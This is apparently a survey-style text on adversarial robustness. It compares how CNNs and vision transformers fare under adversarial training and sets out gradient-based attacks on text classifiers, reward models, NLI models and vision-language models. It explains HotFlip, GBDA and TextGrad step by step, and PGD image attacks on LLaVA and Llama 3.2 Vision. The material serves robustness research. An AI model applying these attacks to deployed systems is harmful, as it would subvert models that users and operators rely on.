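A network's activation function turns each unit's weighted sum z into its output. Most CNNs use ReLU, which outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Transformers usually use GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The two curves look similar, except that ReLU has a corner at zero, where GELU is smooth. As z rises from −0.1 to 0.1, ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while GELU's increases gradually from 0.42 to 0.58.

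Bai and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by training a ResNet-50 with each function against one-step PGD at a budget of 4/255. These are the accuracies in percent at the same budget:

| Model | Activation | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 38.70 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
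| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 43.95 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised the CNN's robust accuracy by nine points and eliminated the transformer's lead. Bai and colleagues did not train the transformer, DeiT-S, with ReLU, so the results do not show how much its robustness depends on GELU.

Bai and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute the improvement from GELU to its smoothness. Each step of a training attack changes the image in a direction chosen from the gradient at the step's starting point. In a ReLU network, the step switches some units on and others off, and each switch changes the gradient abruptly. The gradient of a GELU network changes more gradually, so the step is more likely to raise the loss as predicted, and the network trains on more damaging examples.

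Smoothness also matters for the weight updates. When adversarial training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, it treats the perturbation as fixed, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss if the loss is continuously differentiable and the perturbation maximizes it. The loss of a ReLU network is not continuously differentiable, but in practice it still falls during training.

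If ReLU lowers robustness mainly by weakening the training attack, a stronger training attack should recover some of the loss, and there is some evidence that it does. Singh and colleagues list another ResNet-50, which its developers trained with three attack steps per batch, at 33.18 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. That is much closer to the accuracy of Bai and colleagues' GELU network than to that of their ReLU network. The comparison is relevant only if the other network has the usual ReLU units, and its training recipe may differ from Bai and colleagues' in other ways.

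### No single recipe suits both architectures

In the comparison above, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were trained with different optimizers and data augmentation because neither trained well with the other's recipe. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S on attacked images with its usual heavy augmentation, it reached only about 4 percent accuracy under five-step PGD. They concluded that attacks and heavy augmentation together made the images too hard to learn from. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised the accuracy to about 44 percent.

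DeiT-S also avoided the collapse when trained with the CNN's recipe, which has a different optimizer and no heavy augmentation. But its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 31.9 percent, 8.4 points lower than with its own recipe. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimizer and became very unstable with the transformer's augmentation.

DeiT-S would therefore have done much worse than the GELU ResNet-50 if both had been trained identically, whereas the two did equally well when each was trained with a suitable recipe. The second comparison is more useful for choosing an architecture, but its result would change if someone found a better recipe for one of the models.

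### The convolutional stem

The stem of a network turns pixels into the first set of vectors. A standard ViT has a patch stem, which handles each 16 × 16 pixel patch separately. ConvNeXt, a CNN, also has a patch stem, but its patches are only 4 × 4 pixels.

A convolutional stem instead shrinks the image in several smaller stages. For the ViT, Singh and colleagues used four convolutional layers that each halve the image's height and width, so the result has one vector per 16 × 16 pixels, as before. A normalization step and a GELU follow each layer. ConvNeXt needed only two such layers, with overlapping 3 × 3 filters. The convolutional stem increases ViT-S from 22.1 to 22.8 million parameters and leaves ConvNeXt-T at about 28.6 million.

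Singh and colleagues trained both models with each stem and added three improvements to the training in turn. The basic version started from random weights, used only random cropping as augmentation and ran for 50 epochs. The figures are robust accuracies in percent under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Training | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S, patch stem | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
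|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Adding clean pre-training | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Adding heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| Extending to 300 epochs | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

The convolutional stem adds at most one point to ConvNeXt-T at any stage. It adds 2.6 points to ViT-S with basic training and between 4.1 and 5.2 at later stages. The later figures may overstate its effect, because the models with convolutional stems got extra training that the models with patch stems did not. No pre-trained models with convolutional stems were available, so Singh and colleagues attached a new stem to an existing model and trained the whole network on clean images for another 100 epochs.

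Pre-training here means starting adversarial training from a network that already classifies clean ImageNet images. It requires no additional images, and pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k gave no further benefit. With the convolutional stem, pre-training raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points for ConvNeXt-T and 9.9 points for ViT-S. Adversarial training from random weights is difficult and sometimes fails, so starting with a low loss on clean images helps most with the architecture that is harder to train.

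Heavy augmentation then added 5.3 points to ConvNeXt-T and took 0.3 from ViT-S. Extending the training to 300 epochs added 2.0 points to ConvNeXt-T and 4.1 to ViT-S. Singh and colleagues argue that augmentation makes the task harder and ViTs need more time to benefit from it. These gains depend on the order of the steps. A ConvNeXt trained from random weights failed to train with heavy augmentation, so the 5.3 points come from augmentation and pre-training together. The table has no result for 300 epochs without augmentation.

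The ranking of the architectures depends on the stage of training at which they are compared. After pre-training, ViT-S with the convolutional stem leads the equivalent ConvNeXt-T by 2.1 points, but it trails by 3.5 points once augmentation is added and by 1.4 at the end. Overall, the better recipe added 11.9 points to ConvNeXt-T and 13.7 to ViT-S, far more than any difference between the two in the table.

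### Attention compared with convolution

ViT and ConvNeXt differ in too many ways for the table to show whether attention makes a network more or less robust than convolution does. Singh and colleagues also trained Isotropic ConvNeXt, which has the same layout as a ViT, including the 16 × 16 patches and a constant-size grid of vectors, but uses convolutions instead of attention.

With patch stems, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S and ViT-S had almost the same robust accuracy at every stage, from 31.7 and 31.8 percent with basic training to 44.2 and 44.0 percent at the end. With convolutional stems, ViT-S finished 2.2 points ahead. The ordinary ConvNeXt-T, which starts with small patches and shrinks its grid in steps, scored 48.6 percent with a patch stem. Its lead over ViT-S therefore probably comes from this layout, and perhaps from having a quarter more parameters, rather than from convolution.

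Large models trained with one recipe also show that a model's robustness ranking without adversarial training is a poor guide to its ranking with it. Swin shrinks its grid in steps, as ConvNeXt does, but uses attention. In the previous section, AutoAttack left an ordinarily trained Swin-S with lower accuracy than two ResNets. With adversarial training, Swin is one of the most robust architectures. RobustBench lists a Swin-B at 56.16 percent robust accuracy and a ConvNeXt-B from the same paper at 55.82 percent. The larger versions reach 59.56 and 58.48 percent, respectively. According to Singh and colleagues, both base-sized models were trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps.

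The choice of attack can still affect comparisons this close. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives scores for many of the leaderboard's ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Singh and colleagues' small ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem leads their small ViT by 3.3 points under PGD (55.1 to 51.8 percent) but by only 0.6 points, or six images, under AutoAttack (50.1 to 49.5). A WideResNet-50-2 scores higher than the small XCiT under PGD (48.4 to 46.0 percent) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4 to 43.1). AutoAttack lowers most of the scores by another two to six points, far less than the 32-point drop it caused for the ordinarily trained Swin-S.

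### More pixels at test time

Enlarging the test images can make a network more robust at the same L-infinity budget, although it should make the network easier to attack if vulnerability grows with the number of inputs. Singh and colleagues tested eight models that had trained only on images of 224 × 224 pixels, and all eight were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels a side. For the base-sized ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 56.1 to 57.3 percent when they enlarged the images to 256 × 256, which gives the attacker 31 percent more values to change.

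Larger images also help the model. Clean accuracy for the same ConvNeXt rose by 1.0 point at 256 pixels and 1.8 at 288, and at moderate budgets this gain outweighed the attacker's advantage. At a budget of 8/255, however, robust accuracy was 30.4 percent at 224 pixels, 31.0 at 256 and 27.9 at 320, where the attacker has twice as many values to change as at 224. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that adversarial training could stop vulnerability from depending on image size, but these results suggest that it does so only up to a certain budget.

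### Norms not seen in training

The networks discussed so far were trained and tested with L-infinity budgets. Robustness to one norm may not carry over to another, because the allowed perturbations differ in shape. Singh and colleagues also tested networks on two norms not used in training, with an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 color image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 6.1 and an L1 length of 2,361, far over both limits. But an L2 attack can change four values from minimum to maximum, and an L1 attack can change 75 that way, while L-infinity training at 4/255 never changes any value by more than 4/255.

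The table gives AutoAttack accuracies in percent from Singh and colleagues' tests. All the models trained for L-infinity only.

| Model | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Bai and colleagues | 35.54 | 18.16 | 3.90 |
| ViT-S, Bai and colleagues | 36.56 | 41.40 | 21.82 |
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 48.60 | 38.02 | 14.88 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.46 | 48.42 | 24.52 |
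| ViT-S, patch stem | 44.04 | 37.52 | 15.12 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.08 | 50.40 | 26.68 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.14 | 49.12 | 23.34 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.66 | 56.30 | 32.06 |

The transformer and CNN that Bai and colleagues found equally robust are equal only against attacks in the norm they were trained for. Against L2 attacks, the transformer's accuracy is more than twice the CNN's, and against L1 attacks it is more than five times as high. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of several modern architectures, on CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, which also concluded that ViTs' robustness carries over better to unseen attacks.

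These differences also depend on the training recipe, not just on attention. Bai and colleagues' ViT-S is 7.5 points less robust in L-infinity than Singh and colleagues' ViT-S with the same patch stem, but it is more robust in L2 and L1. A recipe that improves robustness in the training norm can therefore reduce it in other norms. For example, heavy augmentation raised the L-infinity accuracy of ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem by 4.9 points but lowered its L2 accuracy by 4.3 points.

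Attention also had no consistent advantage in the comparison with Isotropic ConvNeXt. With patch stems and basic training, ViT-S had an L2 accuracy of 35.5 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. After clean pre-training, ViT-S had the lower accuracy, 34.5 percent compared with 38.3 percent, and after the full recipe the two were less than a point apart.

The convolutional stem affects robustness in the unseen L2 and L1 norms more than in L-infinity. With basic training, it improved ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by half a point in L-infinity, 11.3 points in L2 and 9.8 points in L1. Singh and colleagues also replaced the convolutional stem of InternImage, a recent network, with a patch stem. This lowered robustness in L2 and L1 but left L-infinity robustness unchanged. They say the reason is an open question.

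The benefit of a convolutional stem is much smaller in larger models. After 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem was only 1.5 points more robust in L2 and 1.1 in L1 than one with a patch stem. For ViT-B, the convolutional stem raised robustness by 2.2 points in L2 but lowered it by 1.9 in L1. ViTs are still more robust than ConvNeXts in the unseen norms at this size. ViT-B with a convolutional stem scores about seven points higher than the equivalent ConvNeXt-B in L2 and nine points higher in L1, but 1.5 points lower in L-infinity.

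### The highest scores on CIFAR-10

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, with 93.68 percent clean accuracy and 73.71 percent robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. Its training included 300 million generated images. Mądry and colleagues' network, also a wide ResNet, was 79th, with 44.04 percent robust accuracy.

A transformer that is not on the list scores higher. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-L/2, a large ViT with patches of 2 × 2 pixels, using 50 million images from a diffusion model. It reached 74.97 percent under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 95.76 percent on clean images.

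That result took 10,000 epochs of training; the same architecture had reached 72.17 percent after 2,000. The fairest comparison is between the smaller ViT-B/2, which reached 71.31 percent after 2,000 epochs, and a WideResNet-70-16, which reached 70.69 percent and also trained with 50 million generated images. The ViT is only 0.6 points ahead, but it has a third of the parameters. The optimizer probably does not explain the difference, since switching a smaller WideResNet to the ViT's optimizer improved its robustness by only 0.1 points.

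Extra data made far more difference than the choice between these architectures. Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9 percent when it trained only on CIFAR-10's own images and 73.8 percent when 90 percent of the images were generated. Wu, Song and colleagues attribute the poor performance of ViTs on CIFAR-10 in earlier work to overfitting on too few images. CNNs also benefit from generated images. In two RobustBench entries from one paper, a WideResNet-34-10 trained without them reached 57.09 percent robust accuracy, while a shallower WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million reached 67.73 percent.

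Some architectural additions have raised AutoAttack scores without making networks more robust. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its features. WideResNet-94-16 with this operation scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, the highest figure on the RobustBench leaderboard. An attack that used an approximate gradient for the operation reduced that to 73.10 percent, slightly less than the original network's score. The same attack reduced another MeanSparse model's accuracy from 72.08 to 68.94 percent, again below the network it was built on. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, so adding MeanSparse did not improve either network's rank.

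### The highest scores on ImageNet

In May 2026, the top ImageNet model on RobustBench was a Swin-L with 59.68 percent robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. As with CIFAR-10, the list omits a model with a higher score. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained ViT-g, a plain ViT with about a billion parameters, on DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The model reached 71.0 percent under AutoAttack at the same budget, on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses.

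Web images have captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues used a fixed text encoder already trained to match captions to images. They trained the ViT to give each image a vector close to its caption's vector, while the attack changed the image to push the two vectors apart.

Running a multi-step attack on so many full-size images would have taken a great deal of computation, so Wang and colleagues did most of the training on images of 112 × 112 pixels with one attack step, then trained briefly at 224 × 224 with three steps. In a test with ViT-B on ImageNet alone, this schedule cut the computation for the first stage to a quarter and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5 to 52.5 percent. Without the second stage, accuracy was 39.3 percent.

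ViT-g was trained only against L-infinity attacks, but it also exceeded the best earlier results for such models by 14.2 points in L2 and 12.9 in L1, slightly more than its 11.4-point gain in L-infinity. On ImageNet, scaling up the model and the data together has therefore improved robustness in all three norms, whereas some of Singh and colleagues' changes to the training recipe improved it in one norm but reduced it in the others.

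## How gradients are turned into word changes

Gradient attacks on images work because a pixel can change by a small amount, but words have no equivalent small change. An attacker can compute an FGSM step on a token's embedding, but the result almost never matches the embedding of a real token.

Suppose that embeddings have only two values, that the current word is at (0, 0) and that the gradient there is (2, −1). With a budget of 0.1, FGSM moves the word to (0.1, −0.1), which is not the embedding of any word. The attacker could then substitute the real word nearest to that point. If the closest alternative is at (0.4, −0.2), it is 0.32 away from the point and the original word is only 0.14 away, so the attack returns the original sentence.

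A budget above about 0.17 would reach the alternative word. Suppose a third word lies at (1, 0.5). Based on the gradient, this word should raise the loss more, but no budget makes it the nearest word to the FGSM point, because the sign step always goes in the direction (1, −1).

The nearest word can also have the wrong meaning. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbors of "good" in a network first trained to predict text. The two words were close because they fit the same sentences.

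Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested this approach on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, moving the embeddings along the gradient's sign and replacing each one with the nearest word. On short Yelp reviews, this lowered one classifier's accuracy from 96.8 to 72.7 percent, but the changed reviews had a word-overlap score of only 2.7 out of 100 with the originals. HotFlip, an attack that chooses individual word swaps, lowered accuracy to 75.3 percent with an overlap score of 80.0. Steps small enough to leave most words unchanged have little effect on accuracy, while larger steps change many words at once and produce what Xu and colleagues call word salad.

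A trained decoder can replace the nearest-word search. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) applies FGSM to a vector that represents the text, and a decoder turns the result back into tokens. This always produces text, but the perturbation budget limits the change in the vector rather than the number of words changed.

### Scoring every possible swap

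Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose among real tokens instead of moving away from them. If g is the gradient at the current token's embedding e(current), the estimated effect of replacing it with token w is

change in loss ≈ g · ( e(w) − e(current) )

In the two-value example, the swap to (0.4, −0.2) scores 2 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.0, and the swap to (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5, so HotFlip would choose the second.

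Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same score in terms of one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. A swap changes the old token's entry from 1 to 0 and the new token's entry from 0 to 1, so its score is the gradient for the new token's entry minus the gradient for the old token's entry.

HotFlip is fast because it scores every possible swap with one run of the model and one backpropagation pass. A text of 22 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 660,000 possible single swaps, and testing each one directly would take a separate run of the model. To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partly changed texts and recomputes the gradient for each before choosing the next swap. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the same score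 to find the token changes in a model's written reasoning that would most harm another model trained on it.

The score is a linear approximation, like FGSM's, but it has to hold over a much longer distance. An image attacker can shorten the step until the approximation is accurate, while a swap always covers the full distance between two embeddings. Suppose that the true change in loss on moving to a point (a, b) is

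2a − b − (a² + b²)

The gradient at (0, 0) is still (2, −1), but the ranking of the two swaps reverses:

| New word | Distance | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −0.2) | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The error in this example grows with the square of the distance, so the second word, which is 2.5 times as far away, has an error 6.25 times as large.

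Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how reliable such estimates are when searching for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of the language model Gemma 2 2B. When they drew swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, helpful swaps were almost as common near the bottom of this shortlist as near the top, although the largest improvements were concentrated at the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, helpful swaps were more common among the higher-ranked ones. The gradient is therefore more useful for narrowing the vocabulary than for picking the best swap from a shortlist, so an attacker should run the model on several candidates before choosing one. A classifier's loss might behave differently from the internal feature in these tests.

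HotFlip worked much better on characters than on words. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads news stories character by character, and let the attack change up to 10 percent of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of the stories, even when success required the classifier to give the wrong label a confidence of at least 0.9. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from world news to science and technology. People's median accuracy was 87.49 percent on clean stories and 85.71 percent on altered ones, so the changes rarely hid the meaning.

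When attacking a word-level classifier of film reviews, HotFlip replaces a word only with one that has a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and it leaves common function words unchanged. With one or two swaps per sentence, it produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2 percent of the sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly. The paper suggests that character models are more fragile because they compute an embedding for any string, including misspellings, which gives an attacker many more points to choose from.

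The strict rules also help explain the low success rate. When Hou and colleagues let HotFlip change up to a quarter of the words in the same kind of film reviews, it succeeded against BERT 56.07 percent of the time.

### Searching over probabilities

Guo and colleagues avoided single long jumps by optimizing the probability of each token at each position. These probabilities can change gradually, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. The attack, called GBDA, runs as follows:

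1. Set up a matrix Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Set the entry for each original token to 12 or 15 and all the others to zero. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities. With 30,000 tokens, a starting value of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84 percent, and 15 gives it about 99 percent.
2. Draw a batch of ten random samples from a smooth approximation of these probabilities, the Gumbel-softmax distribution. Each sample assigns weights to the tokens at every position, and most of the weight usually goes to one token.
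3. Average the token embeddings using these weights, run the target model on the result and compute a margin loss like Carlini and Wagner's.
4. Add a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable and another for text whose meaning seems to differ from the original's.
5. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to Θ, update Θ to lower the total, and repeat from the second step, for 100 rounds altogether.
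6. Draw actual tokens from the final probabilities, up to 100 times, and stop at the first text that the model misclassifies.

The second step is necessary because choosing a token at random has no useful derivative. One exact way to make the choice is to add random noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to every entry in a row and pick the token with the largest total. Gumbel-softmax replaces this last operation with a smooth one. The weight of token j at position i is

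exp( (Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ) / T ) / Σᵥ exp( (Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ) / T )

where g is the noise, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a temperature. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but about 0.99995 and 0.00005 at 0.1. Low temperatures therefore keep the averaged embedding close to that of a real token. Without this, the attack could settle on a mixture of words that fools the model even though none of the words does so alone.

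The fluency penalty uses a language model to estimate how likely each token is given the ones before it. The similarity penalty uses BERTScore, which represents every token by a vector that depends on its context, matches each original token to the most similar one in the new text, and gives rare tokens more weight. Both penalties have gradients, so GBDA can optimize them together with the attack.

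These penalties can keep the text readable without preserving its meaning. Guo and colleagues attacked a news report about the European Union's accession talks with Turkey. Without the fluency penalty, the attack produced nonsense such as "Thecom Commission". With the penalty, the text was readable, but the talks were now with Barcelona. In both cases, the classifier changed its label from world news to business. A reader would probably still call the fluent version world news, so the classifier made a real mistake.

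Another difficulty is that the attack chooses tokens, but a user submits text, which the model's tokenizer may split differently. For example, the attack might choose "jui" followed by "cy" to spell "juicy", which the tokenizer would split into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that retokenizing the text changed about 2 percent of tokens and rarely made an attack fail. They converted every result to text and back to tokens before scoring it.

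GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 95.1 to 2.5 percent, a success rate of about 97 percent. Hou and colleagues measured a success rate of only 70.28 percent on the same task. Much of the difference is probably because they allowed at most a quarter of the words to change, while GBDA's penalties discourage changes without capping their number. GBDA also can't insert or delete tokens. For a text of 22 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, it optimizes 660,000 values, though it may swap only a few tokens.

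### Adapting PGD to words

TextGrad, Hou and colleagues' attack, optimizes far fewer values and limits the number of changes. It first runs a masked language model, which predicts the words that fit each position, and keeps the top predictions as candidates. It then optimizes the probability of changing each position and the probability of choosing each candidate there. The probabilities of changing positions can add up to no more than the edit budget, and the candidate probabilities at each position must add up to 1.

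In each round, TextGrad draws 20 random texts from the current probabilities and averages their gradients. The model therefore processes real tokens instead of GBDA's weighted averages. As in a PGD step, the attack then moves the probabilities along the averaged gradient and projects them back into the allowed set.

For example, suppose the budget is two changes and, after a gradient step, the probabilities of changing four words are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. These add up to 2.8, so the projection subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 2. This limits the expected number of changed words, whereas projection in an image attack limits how far each pixel moves. A single random draw can still change more than two words.

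TextGrad also uses a margin loss and a penalty for words to which the masked language model assigns low probability in context. The margin loss is zero once the attacked model gives a wrong answer, so only the fluency penalty then affects the update. With cross-entropy, the updates would keep increasing the attacked model's confidence in its mistake, possibly making the text less readable.

On film reviews, TextGrad fooled BERT on 93.5 percent of examples in an average of 3.65 seconds each, while GBDA fooled it on 85.7 percent in 11.44 seconds. After five rounds, TextGrad beat the best gradient-free attacks on every dataset tested. HotFlip also uses gradients but succeeded on 56.07 percent of examples in the same comparison, so an attacker who has the gradient still needs a good search method.

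### Perturbing embeddings directly

A researcher can also feed the perturbed embeddings directly into the network without converting them to words. Miyato and colleagues did this during training, using a single step along the gradient with an L2 budget. They normalized the embeddings first because the network could otherwise learn embeddings so large that the perturbation had little effect.

"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" perturbs word embeddings during training to make the network's output change more smoothly, so that it makes fewer mistakes on ordinary text. The paper does not present the method as a defense, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker who submits text presumably can't reach the embedding layer. On a set of film reviews, the error rate fell from 7.39 to 5.91 percent with a version that looks, without using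 labels, for the perturbation that most changes the network's output. Random noise helped less than adversarial perturbations.

A successful embedding attack therefore doesn't prove that a real sentence fools the model. In the two-value example, the model might fail at (0.1, −0.1) but give the right answer for all three words. A model that resists such an attack may still be vulnerable to word swaps. Training against every perturbation of length 0.2 around the current word would not cover the word at (0.4, −0.2), which is 0.45 away.

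As expected from this reasoning, training on real character swaps protected a classifier better than training on perturbed embeddings. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their character-level news classifier in several ways and attacked each version with HotFlip. The attack succeeded 98.16 percent of the time after ordinary training, 87.43 percent after training on perturbed embeddings and 69.32 percent after training on real character swaps.

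Hou and colleagues found a larger difference with BERT on film reviews. Under TextGrad, the model's accuracy was 6.04 percent after ordinary training and between 6.47 and 10.15 percent after four kinds of training on perturbed embeddings. Training on TextGrad's word swaps raised accuracy under attack to 50.58 percent but lowered accuracy on clean text from 93.14 to 80.40 percent. Part of the gain comes from testing with the same attack used in training. Against BERT-Attack, which doesn't use gradients, the model trained on word swaps had 27.62 percent accuracy, compared with 12.63 percent for the ordinarily trained model.

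In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) report a similar pattern in newer models. They trained two models that rank search results and a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. Training with one PGD step on the embeddings lowered the loss on clean text for all three, but HotFlip swaps still succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of cases. These rates are high partly because the attack could make up to 512 edits, so the number of edits it needed is more informative. For the reward model, the attack needed an average of 94 edits after ordinary training, 123 after training on embeddings and 258 after training on HotFlip swaps.

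Some methods make embedding perturbations easier to turn into text. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts them to directions that point toward real words, then finds the word with the largest perturbation and swaps in the word that perturbation points to. In one review, changing "this" to "that" switched the prediction from negative to positive. Earlier embedding methods hardly ever produced such examples. The new word may lie much farther from the original than the perturbation reaches, so the swap must be tested by running the model on the rewritten sentence.

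### Models that answer in words but accept images

The obstacle is discrete input, and discrete output doesn't cause the same problem. A vision-language model, for example, takes an image and a question and answers in text. Its image encoder turns the pixels into vectors that the language model can use, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the pixels and run ordinary PGD on the image without changing the question.

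Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two such models in this way. LLaVA-1.5-13B converts the output of a ViT into the language model's embedding space with a simple learned layer. Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger ViT and passes image information to the language model through extra attention layers. Fox and colleagues used 500 questions about photographs from VQA v2, a standard test of visual question answering. They gave PGD full access to each model and tried L-infinity budgets from 2/255 to the full pixel range, with between 5 and 30 steps. The attack aimed to make the answers worse, not to produce any particular answer. These are some of the resulting accuracies in percent:

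| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

Image changes of up to 2/255, which are hard to see, lowered both models' scores by about seven percentage points. At the largest budget, LLaVA lost 36.0 points and Llama lost 10.2 from a clean score of 41.6 percent in that run. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust than LLaVA, especially at large budgets, and suggest that its attention layers or its much larger training set may be the reason.

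The comparison is weak because Llama already got most questions wrong without an attack, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Meta reports 75.2 percent accuracy for Llama on the full test, and Fox and colleagues think their prompt format or image processing probably caused the shortfall. At 16/255, LLaVA lost more percentage points than Llama (10.6 against 6.6), but Llama lost a larger share of its correct answers (about 15 percent against 12), so the ranking at that budget depends on the measure.

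The attack also seems weak. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0 to 37.4 percent as the budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255, although the larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows. With 500 questions, the margin of error is three to four points, which could account for most of the rise. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole photograph, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Guessing must account for some of these correct answers, and lenient scoring may account for others. An answer was accepted if it contained a correct one or formed part of one, so "no" would match "snow".

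The accuracy losses are therefore better read as a minimum than as a measure of the two models' robustness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schlarmann and Hein in which perturbations of only 1/255 let an attacker fully control the image captions produced by another vision-language model, OpenFlamingo.

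## How natural-language inference models fare under gradient attack

Gradient attacks on natural-language inference (NLI) models lower measured accuracy nearly as much as attacks on image classifiers do. The best attacks leave BERT with less than 10 percent accuracy. But changing one word can change whether a premise entails a hypothesis, so some of the answers counted as mistakes are correct.

### Attacks on the hypothesis and on the premise

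Guo and colleagues tested GBDA, their attack that optimizes the probability of each token, on 1,000 random pairs from MNLI, a large NLI collection. The results below are accuracies in percent on its "matched" test set, which has the same kinds of text as the training data:

| Model | Clean | Hypothesis attacked | Premise attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 | 81.7 | 2.8 | 11.0 |
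| XLM | 76.9 | 1.3 | 8.4 |

Guo and colleagues print the last two columns as pairs, such as 7.1/10.2, in which the first number appears to be for attacks on the hypothesis and the second for attacks on the premise. They give similar pairs for two older attacks, TextFooler (9.6/25.3) and BERT-Attack (7.9/11.9). *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the first number of each pair in a table where the attacks change only the hypothesis.

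Premises are harder to attack than hypotheses, probably because they are longer. One swap changes a smaller share of a premise and may fall on a detail the hypothesis doesn't mention. Holding one text fixed is realistic for some systems, such as automated fact-checking, where an attacker may write the claim but not control the evidence. An attacker who could change both texts would do at least as well as one limited to the hypothesis.

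The table does not rank the three models fairly, because GBDA penalizes changes in meaning instead of limiting them, and it computes the penalty with a different language model for each target. When it attacked hypotheses, the new sentences had an average similarity to the originals of 0.87 for BERT but only 0.74 for XLM (identical sentences score 1), so BERT faced milder changes. The order also depends on which text the attacker changes, since GPT-2 has the highest accuracy under attacks on the premise.

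Perturbations computed on GPT-2 lowered BERT's accuracy to 2.3 percent rather than 7.1 percent, but the attacker could try up to 1,000 texts instead of 100, and the average similarity fell to 0.75.

### One word can change the right answer

The premise "Two women are playing chess in a park" entails the hypothesis "The women are playing a game". Suppose a model labels this pair correctly, and an attacker then inserts one word to make the hypothesis "The women are not playing a game", which changes the correct label to contradiction.

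If the model answers "contradiction", it is right about both pairs, but the attack program records a successful attack because the new answer differs from the old label. The program records a failed attack if the model still answers "entailment", even though that is a serious mistake.

GBDA and TextGrad (Hou and colleagues' version of PGD for words) cannot insert words, but replacing a word can have the same effect as an insertion. For example, changing "game" to "duet" produces a fluent sentence that the premise contradicts.

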